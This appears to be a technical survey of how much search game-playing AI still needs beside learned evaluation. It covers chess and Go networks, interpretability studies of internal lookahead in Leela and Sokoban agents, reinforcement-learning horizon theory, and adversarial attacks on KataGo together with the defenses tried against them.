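| 1 move | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 3 | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 5 | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 7 | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 9 | 58.0% |

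Part of the decline comes from having more moves to get right, but the first move also gets harder. Assuming a mate in five becomes an average mate in four after the first move, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time, compared with about 94% for the first move of a mate in three. A plain search to nine plies would find all of these mates, even with an evaluation function that only counted pieces.

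In 71% of the puzzle positions where the network chose a wrong move, the right move was its second choice. This helps explain why a small search adds so much, since searching the network's top few moves will usually include the right one.

Puzzle scores are a poor way to judge whether a network can do without search, because a network can improve at puzzles while getting worse at play. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game have no winning move to find, so a player that always looks for one will often choose badly.

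### Language models

Language models can also look ahead, by writing out lines of play before choosing a move. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested this with a model of 2.7 billion parameters. It has the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on written records of positions, moves and scores for four board games, so it cannot hold a conversation.

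The model reads a position and writes out the legal moves with a winning chance for each. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so it does not need a separate program to track the board. It almost never makes a mistake in either task, even in random positions that could not arise in normal play. Without search, it was rated 2923 in a tournament where Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2926. These ratings come from matches against Stockfish at various strengths and are not comparable with the 2299 on the other scale.

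Schultz and colleagues then added search in two ways. In external search, an ordinary program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and uses the model to generate the moves, values and new positions.

| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 286 |

From 100 simulations onward, each doubling added about 50 points. That is close to Hyatt's estimate of 50 to 70 points for doubling a conventional program's time, although this program examined thousands of positions instead of millions.

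In internal search, the model does the whole search itself. Schultz and colleagues converted minimax trees into text and trained the model to write such a tree before giving its move. For each promising move, the model writes the new position, lists the best replies with their values, and carries the results back to the starting position. The instructions set how many moves it considers and how deep it goes. It wrote a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of a sample of 5,980 positions.

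Depth counts from 0, as in GNU Backgammon. Depth 0 is the model's ordinary list of scored moves, so depth 1 corresponds to two plies. In one example, the model first ranked a losing move highest. After writing out the replies to its three highest-ranked moves, it switched to a capture, the only winning move. Its rating rose steadily as Schultz and colleagues allowed it larger trees, up to four moves wide and three plies deep. They stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model had not learned to finish won games quickly.

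General language models, which learn from all kinds of text, play much worse. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a surprising early exception. Ruoss and colleagues gave it the moves of each game as text to continue. It earned a rating of 1755 on Lichess, mostly against programs, and solved 66.5% of the researchers' puzzles. It was not designed for chess and did no visible calculation before it moved. At the time, the newer GPT-4 had trouble finishing a game without an illegal move.

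Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, could in principle search in words. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) names OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament for language models in 2025, as the best of them at chess. As of April 2026, its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. General models have improved quickly since then, so this may no longer hold. Schultz and colleagues' results suggest that writing the search as text is not the obstacle, since a language model can search usefully this way if it already evaluates positions well and has seen examples of such searches.

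### How much search still adds

The table compares networks with and without search. Only AlphaZero and Leela share a rating scale, so comparing the gains from search is safer than comparing the ratings.

| Network | Policy alone | One ply, using values | With search | Gain over policy | Gain over one ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3055 | – | 5185 (5 seconds) | 2,130 | – |
| AlphaZero (chess, 2020 version) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) | 693 | 478 |
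| Leela Chess Zero (T82 network) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) | 566 | 440 |
| Schultz and colleagues' model (chess) | – | 2923 | 3131 (500 simulations) | – | 208 |

Search adds less to stronger networks, but the gain is still large. Leela's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, and it gained 127 points less from the same number of simulations. Leela's gain over one-ply play was 38 points smaller than AlphaZero's, a difference close to the margin of error. Leela with 400 simulations would still be expected to score about 93% against the same network playing at one ply. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, both versions took about 0.12 seconds per move, because the one-ply version evaluated the moves one after another.

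Monroe and colleagues found the same effect. Without search, Chessformer was 278 to 298 points stronger than the older Leela network. When each network guided Leela's full search, the difference shrank to a little over 100 points. Search made up for many of the weaker network's mistakes, although draws between strong programs also make differences look smaller.

The gain from search looks much larger in Go than in chess, partly because AlphaGo Zero searched for longer and because Go games are hardly ever drawn. AlphaGo Zero's network dates from 2017, so the comparison doesn't show how well a newer Go network would play without search.

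In chess, a trained network can now replace enough search to play fast games at master level or better, but it cannot yet match programs that search. In Schultz and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish at full strength was rated 3474 with two seconds per move, 551 points above their model without search. That gap gives the model an expected score of about 4% against Stockfish. When the model searches with 2,000 simulations, its expected score rises to about 18%.

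## Do networks that play without search look ahead internally?

A chess network that plays without search chooses a move in a single pass through its layers. It may only recognize patterns that usually call for a certain move, or it may work out some of the moves that would follow. Tests on networks from Leela Chess Zero suggest that they look ahead in some tactical positions, usually to the third ply and sometimes to the fifth. The tests don't show that these networks carry out a general search.

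### How to test for internal lookahead

A network's moves alone don't show whether it looks ahead. If it solves a puzzle that requires three plies of search, it may have calculated the line or learned to recognize such positions from millions of games. Researchers therefore examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

Leela's networks are easier to study than most because they keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4 before White moves the knight.

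Researchers can test for look-ahead by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a later move from the network's activations, then testing it on new puzzles. A complex probe might compute the move itself, so they keep the probe simple and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on a network with random weights. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the move, but not that the network uses it.

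Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. Suppose a second version of the puzzle has an extra pawn on h6, which blocks the rook's check and makes the sacrifice a mistake.

1. The researchers run the network on both versions and save the activations.
2. They run it on the original again, but at one layer they replace the activations for a single square, such as h4, with those from the altered version.
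3. They measure how much the probability of the knight sacrifice falls.

The two versions differ only on h6. If replacing the activations for h4 makes the sacrifice much less likely, those activations must contain information that affects the network's first move.

### The third ply

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's T82 network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They wanted positions that are hard to solve by simple recognition, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a much smaller network could solve. They then kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore apply to positions where lookahead is especially likely, not to ordinary play.

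The researchers also made one small change to each original position, chosen so that Leela rated the original best move much lower but the smaller network's rating of it hardly changed. This ruled out many changes with obvious effects, such as a new pawn attacking the square where the moving piece would land.

They measured the effects in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third ply (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also recorded, for each puzzle, the largest effect of patching any square other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third plies. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

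The important square was the altered square in the early layers, the destination of the third ply in the middle layers, and the destination of the first ply in the last layers. One would expect this order if the network first works out the later move and then uses it to choose the immediate one. But h4 could also be important because the network has learned a pattern, for example that this sacrifice works when a rook can reach the h-file.

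The network's attention heads, which move information between squares, provide further evidence of look-ahead. One of the 360 heads, L12H12, often carries information from the destination square of the third ply to that of the first. The head has 4,096 links, one for each ordered pair of squares, including each square paired with itself. Setting only the link from the third-ply destination to the first-ply destination to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

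Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose links follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If a rook is due to land on h4, the rook heads could help compute what it would attack from there. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third ply's destination, except back to the square the piece came from. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The same heads serve many positions, which is harder to explain if the network had memorized a separate pattern for each tactic.

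A probe predicted the destination of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a random network. Such accuracy was possible because each puzzle has one best line, which Leela plays correctly.

In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, most of the effects were weaker, and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Some of what the researchers found may therefore be specific to sacrifices. They also tested only one line of play in each position, so they could not tell whether the network compares several.

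### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network to look for the player's next two moves, at plies 5 and 7. Patching the destination of the fifth ply had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but its size depended on how the moves fitted together:

- It was strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move and the player then moved somewhere else.
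- It was moderate when the last three moves all went to different squares.
- It was weak when the player moved to the square the opponent had just moved to, usually to recapture.

The third ply followed the same order, and the seventh partly did. The head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh plies in some of these patterns. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths. Cruz found that L12H12 mattered more when mate was near, and that a second head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines without a checkmate.

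The network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at about the seventh ply. Patching the destination square of the seventh-ply move had only a small effect, and the probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz had only about 2,200 puzzles of this length, even after relaxing the selection rules. The paper's "seven moves ahead" means seven plies, including the move the network is about to play.

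The evidence is weaker for the opponent's moves. Probes could predict the second and fourth plies, but patching their destination squares had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues got the same result for the second ply and suggested that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. Minimax search depends on the opponent's replies, so the evidence that the network does something similar is incomplete.

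Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with confidence how each line would continue. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the third ply of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore seems to look ahead along both lines, and the results affect which first move it chooses.

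That is closer to search than following a single line, but the evidence is limited. The effects were smaller than in the main experiments, and the groups of puzzles in the published results contained 36 to 111 positions each. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

A newer Leela network, BT4, also seems to handle candidate moves separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down its calculations into simpler features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features, though random sets would have shared just 0.2%. In one example, they also found the kind of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues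 had reported.

These calculations can be unreliable. In another example, White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture at 36%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the queen move's probability to 92%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that exaggerated White's need to defend. A one-ply search that recognized checkmate would always find a mate in one.

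### Finding the right move and not playing it

Sometimes a network finds the right move in its middle layers but plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues studied this in the T82 network by switching off its later layers and reading out the move it would play without them. They also had these shortened versions play each other.

| Last layer used | Elo rating |
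|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

More than half of the network's strength appears after layer 11. L12H12 is in layer 12, which is consistent with lookahead contributing to that strength, but these layers also do much else.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that the network solved at an earlier layer but got wrong in its final output. In 87% of them, the right line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Lookahead still seemed to work in these positions. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the special link in L12H12 still made the right move less likely.

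The researchers suspected that the last layers made the network play too cautiously. They adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before, so caution was sometimes right.

A minimax program that finds a forced mate plays it, but in Leela's network other influences on the choice of move can outweigh the result of internal lookahead. Even a little real search would correct most of these mistakes, because in 97% of the puzzles the network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it chose. This helps explain why Leela plays better when it scores the position after every legal move than when it relies on its policy alone.

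### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, without a planning program or a model of the rules. Their network is recurrent, unlike Leela's. It applies the same layers several times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. The best version solved 99% of the standard test levels.

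Guez and colleagues then made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network kept computing while the board stayed the same, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They considered this ability to use extra computation time a sign of planning. But they could not tell from behavior alone what the network was computing during the wait, so later researchers looked inside networks of the same type.

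Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network's activations, signs that the network evaluates them, and an effect on its behavior. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that would not work and found a longer one.

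To test whether the plans affected the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point toward the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

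| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results of the random edits varied widely, but the edits based on real plans worked much better at every layer.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, got similar results on hard levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended about half the time, and in 82% of cases at least one of the three other directions worked. They also found that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours, so it seems to have learned to use them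 for extra planning.

The researchers found no evidence of search in the strict sense, which would mean generating several plans, estimating the result of each and choosing the best. They looked for activations that represented the value of each plan and found none. Giving the network extra time also didn't help more on levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. They had low confidence in this negative result, because the network might search in a way their tests could not detect.

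A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plan:

1. The network marks possible first steps next to the boxes and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. Learned filters extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
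3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form.
4. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

The network stores these paths in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 58%, compared with 11% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also made the filters that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks trained separately.

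Like a search, this process tries out partial plans and abandons bad ones. But it chooses between paths by the strength of their activations, and nobody has shown that it compares their expected results. Sokoban has no opponent or dice, so a plan can be one fixed sequence of moves. A chess network has to allow for the opponent's replies, and the chess studies have not found a mechanism nearly as complete.

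### Language models and backgammon networks

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes experiments on a language model trained on written records of games. Researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board, and it then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, not the real one. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Chess-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves, also represents the board and uses that representation in its calculations. These findings concern the current position, which Leela receives as input but a language model has to reconstruct. They don't show whether the models anticipate later moves.

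Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a backgammon network. TD-Gammon's network had only one hidden layer, so it had no series of layers to work out a play, then a reply, then another play. It could still learn features that substitute for lookahead, such as the chance that the opponent will hit an exposed checker. A probe could test for this by trying to predict the chance of a hit from the hidden units. The probe could not look for a single best line, as the chess probes did, because the next play depends on the dice.

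## How much lookahead does a learned agent need?

TD-Gammon searched one to three plies, but its network estimated the result of a game that normally lasts 50 to 60 plies. An agent can therefore simulate far fewer steps than its horizon, which is how far ahead it takes consequences into account. A chess program that searches twelve plies and then counts the pieces simulates more steps, but it accounts for later events only as far as material predicts them.

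TD-Gammon got its long horizon from training, which passed information about the results of games back to earlier positions. In tasks where rewards arrive throughout, designers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, which multiplies the value of a reward *n* steps away by γ^*n*. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. The agent's horizon is then roughly 100 steps, regardless of how many steps it simulates.

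### The standard bound

A standard result in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) limits how much an agent can lose by searching only part of the way. Suppose it searches *h* steps, adds up the rewards along each line and uses an estimated value for the position at the end. Compared with perfect play, it loses at most

2γ^*h* ε / (1 − γ).

- ε is the largest error in any of the estimated values.
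- γ is the discount factor, which must be below 1.
- *h* is the number of steps searched, with the agent's own candidate action as step 1.

The formula comes from adding up the worst possible mistakes. The estimate lies *h* steps ahead, so discounting shrinks the effect of its error on the current choice to at most γ^*h* ε. The agent might overrate one action and underrate the best one by that much each, so a single decision can lose up to 2γ^*h* ε. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times that amount.

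For example, suppose a task gives between 0 and 1 point per step, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5. A perfect player can earn at most 10 points.

| Steps searched | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.4 |

Halving the evaluation error ε lowers the bound as much as searching six or seven steps further when γ = 0.9, and about 69 steps further when γ = 0.99. Better evaluation therefore becomes more valuable relative to search as the horizon grows.

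The bound is useless for chess and backgammon, which don't discount later results, so γ is 1. Then γ^*h* stays at 1 at any depth, and the formula divides by zero. An alternative is to count decisions, each of which loses at most 2ε. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point, so over 25 decisions this bound allows a loss of 5 points a game, more than the 3 points for losing a backgammon. TD-Gammon lost far less because its errors on competing plays mostly canceled, while the bound assumes they always favor the wrong play.

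### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas gives a more encouraging account of shallow search. It starts from the Bellman equation, in which each position's true value equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the true value of the position that follows. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that choosing actions by one-step lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving this equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent line at the current guess, then solves the simpler equation.

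A small game shows why this can work so well. On each turn, the player chooses between two actions:

- The cautious action earns 1 point, and the game continues with a probability of 90%.
- The bold action earns 4 points, and the game continues with a probability of 50%.

Always playing cautiously earns 10 points on average, and always playing boldly earns 8, so the true value of the game is 10. Suppose a program estimates it at 9. One-step lookahead scores the cautious action at 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and the bold one at 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. This improves the estimate only from 9 to 9.1, but the program picks the cautious action every time and earns an average of 10 points. Any estimate above 7.5 would lead to the same choice.

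With an estimate of 7.2, the program scores the bold action at 7.6 and the cautious one at 7.48, so it plays boldly and earns 8. Searching a second step corrects this. The program first raises its estimate to 7.6, the better of the two scores. It then scores the cautious action at 7.84 and the bold one at 7.80, so it chooses the cautious one.

Only one of the two steps is a Newton step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each of the other steps in a deep search just shrinks the error by the discount factor, which gives the Newton step a better starting point.

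Newton's method gains more from each step as it nears the solution. Tesauro and Galperin saw a hint of the same pattern in backgammon, where rollouts reduced losses by a larger factor for stronger players. Rollouts cut the random player's losses by a factor of 2.5, the linear networks' by 3.2 to 3.9, and those of the networks with hidden units by up to 4.8 and 6.6. The trend is rough, and the 6.6 figure comes from TD-Gammon's evaluation of its own play.

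TD-Gammon's results don't support Bertsekas's argument that the Newton step during play matters most and that prior training is secondary. Training raised the program's win rate against Gammontool from about 1% to 66%, although it used one-step lookahead both before and after. Rollouts by the random player, which are also a single improvement step, still lost about eleven times as much per decision as TD-Gammon did at one ply. A single step helps greatly only if the starting estimates are good.

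### The effective horizon

How far an agent must plan also depends on the task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wanted to explain why common learning algorithms, which begin by acting at random, master some tasks and fail completely at others. They measured difficulty by how much work a very simple planner would need:

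1. It tries every possible sequence of *k* actions from the current point.
2. After each sequence, it acts at random until the end of the task. It does this *m* times and averages the total reward.
3. It adopts the first action of the best sequence, moves on one step and repeats the process.

If a task lasts *T* steps with *A* actions available at each, the planner uses *T*² × *A*^*k* × *m* steps of experience. This equals *T*² × *A*^*H*, where

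*H* = *k* + log_*A*(*m*).

The effective horizon is the smallest *H* that gives the planner at least an even chance of finding a perfect solution. If a task has 100 steps and four actions, and the planner succeeds with *k* = 1 and *m* = 64, then *H* is 1 + 3 = 4 and the planner needs about 2.6 million steps. By comparison, there are about 10^60 possible sequences of 100 actions.

How far ahead an agent must plan can differ from how far away the consequences of its actions are. Suppose every correct action earns a point. The effective horizon is short because one correct action raises the average total even if every later action is random. It stays the same if all the points are awarded at the end. The planner still tries out only one action at a time, though the reward for it may be 100 steps away. The effective horizon is long if only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, because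 almost every random continuation then scores zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 tasks without random events, taken from Atari games, the Procgen video games, and simple grid puzzles. They shortened many tasks so they could list every possible state. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act perfectly by choosing each action as if it would act randomly afterwards. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, solved 77% of these tasks within five million steps, but only 29% of the others.

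The table shows how well three measures predicted the results of PPO and DQN, another common algorithm. The planning window is an older measure of how many steps ahead an agent must count rewards. It covers the whole of the delayed-reward task. The correlations compare predicted and actual learning times on the tasks each algorithm solved. The percentages show how often a measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would solve a task.

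| Measure | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Correct predictions, PPO | Correct predictions, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Worst case, from task length and number of actions | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |

The effective horizon was the best predictor, so difficulty depended more on how much planning a task required than on how far away its rewards were. The advantage is clearer for PPO than for DQN, because DQN solved 75% of the tasks and always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time. For each measure, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the most correct predictions on these same tasks, which inflates all the percentages.

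In another test, they added intermediate rewards to the grid puzzles and used the effective horizon and the planning window to predict how much faster the algorithms would learn. The effective horizon predicted better for PPO (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.20 for the planning window) but worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

The effective horizon measures how much experience an agent needs to learn a task, not how far a trained agent should search. Calculating it requires a complete table of the task, which nobody could make for chess. The measure also doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to tasks with random events and to algorithms that generalize.

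### Taking planning away from MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much planning a learned agent needs by removing parts of the planning in MuZero, a program that searches with a learned model of its task. They used eight tasks: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Sokoban, three video games and three simulated movement tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

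| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, with one-step lookahead for learning | 47 |
| To choose actions during training | 67 |
| To calculate what the network should learn | 69 |
| Both of these | 90 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search was most useful during training, when it produced better examples for the network to learn from. After training, the network no longer needed search in most of the tasks. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

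Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the search during training and tested the resulting networks without search. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Deeper search helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and the video game Ms. Pacman, though a depth of two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. In Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, deeper search made the network worse.

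The number of simulations mattered more. Networks generally learned better with more simulations per move, but too many harmed learning in several tasks, and in Ms. Pacman two seemed to be enough. Learning from so few required a different training rule, because MuZero normally trains its network to match each action's share of the simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did. Two simulations can try at most two actions, so they provide little information about the rest.

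More search after training did not always help. In the tasks other than Go, the median score was about 5 points lower with 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator gave better results, but extra search still typically added only about 2 points.

A different kind of search caused a much larger drop. In Sokoban, the researchers had the program try all five possible actions and choose the one with the highest estimated value. It played far worse than when it just followed its policy network. The value estimates seemed unreliable for actions that the policy rarely chose, because the program had seldom encountered their results. MuZero's normal search mostly avoids such actions.

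Two-step search was enough to train a fairly good player of small-board Go, but it may not be enough to train a champion. The full program won 72% of its games against Pachi, which plays at a strong amateur level. On the full board, AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without it.

### Trading search for training in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search during play a given amount of search during training can replace. The game was Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved copies at many stages. On the 9 × 9 board, selected copies then played with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

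With ten times as much computation in training, a program could use about one-fifteenth as much during play without losing strength. A program that needed 225 units of computation per move would need about 15 after ten times as much training, and about 1 after a hundred times as much. Search can't be reduced any further once the tree contains only the current position.

A program is trained once but searches at every move, so extra training saves computation overall if the program plays enough games. Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could replace each other so easily, having thought that play needed much less. On reflection, Jones decided that the key difference was that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

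Hex on a 9 × 9 board is an easy case, because Jones could train a network to play it almost perfectly in about three hours on one graphics processor. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. In larger games, training may still substitute for search at the same rate, but it would require too much computation long before search became unnecessary. In chess, the strongest networks still gain hundreds of rating points from search.

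### When the learned values are badly wrong

The experiments with MuZero and Hex measured average performance. An opponent can instead look for the positions that a network evaluates worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to do this against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Their program could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

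The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then to surround and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
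| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million simulations per move, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096. That much search would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations.

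Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search gives good scores to lines in which KataGo doesn't respond to the threat, and it runs few simulations of defensive moves. The bound on lookahead depends on the largest error in the values, and here that error is almost as large as it can be, because KataGo puts its chance of winning a lost game at nearly 100%.

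People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, once even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. In ordinary play, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move in the deciding game.

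KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training against a May 2023 version of KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tested two other defenses, one of which was to train KataGo through nine rounds of new attacks and countermeasures. The table includes figures from the project's web pages *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

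| Version of KataGo | Attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

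Search almost completely stopped the separately trained attacker, but only partly stopped the others. It also worked fairly well against a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but fewer when KataGo searched more. The mistake becomes clear within a few moves, whereas a ring may take much longer to capture.

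The remaining defense was to change the network's design. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable all used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a strong Go program with a transformer, but their web page *Vision transformer* reports that the ring attacks still worked. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge these positions.

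*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs lost to the original ring attacker much less often. This is encouraging, but KataGo's earlier defenses also worked until someone trained a new attacker against them.

### Where board games are a poor guide

A Go program can simulate the game exactly. Tesauro and Galperin named this ability as the main requirement for using rollouts in other domains. They didn't consider it much of a burden, because the successful learning programs of the time had all trained in simulators. An agent that deals with people or unfamiliar software usually has no such simulator.

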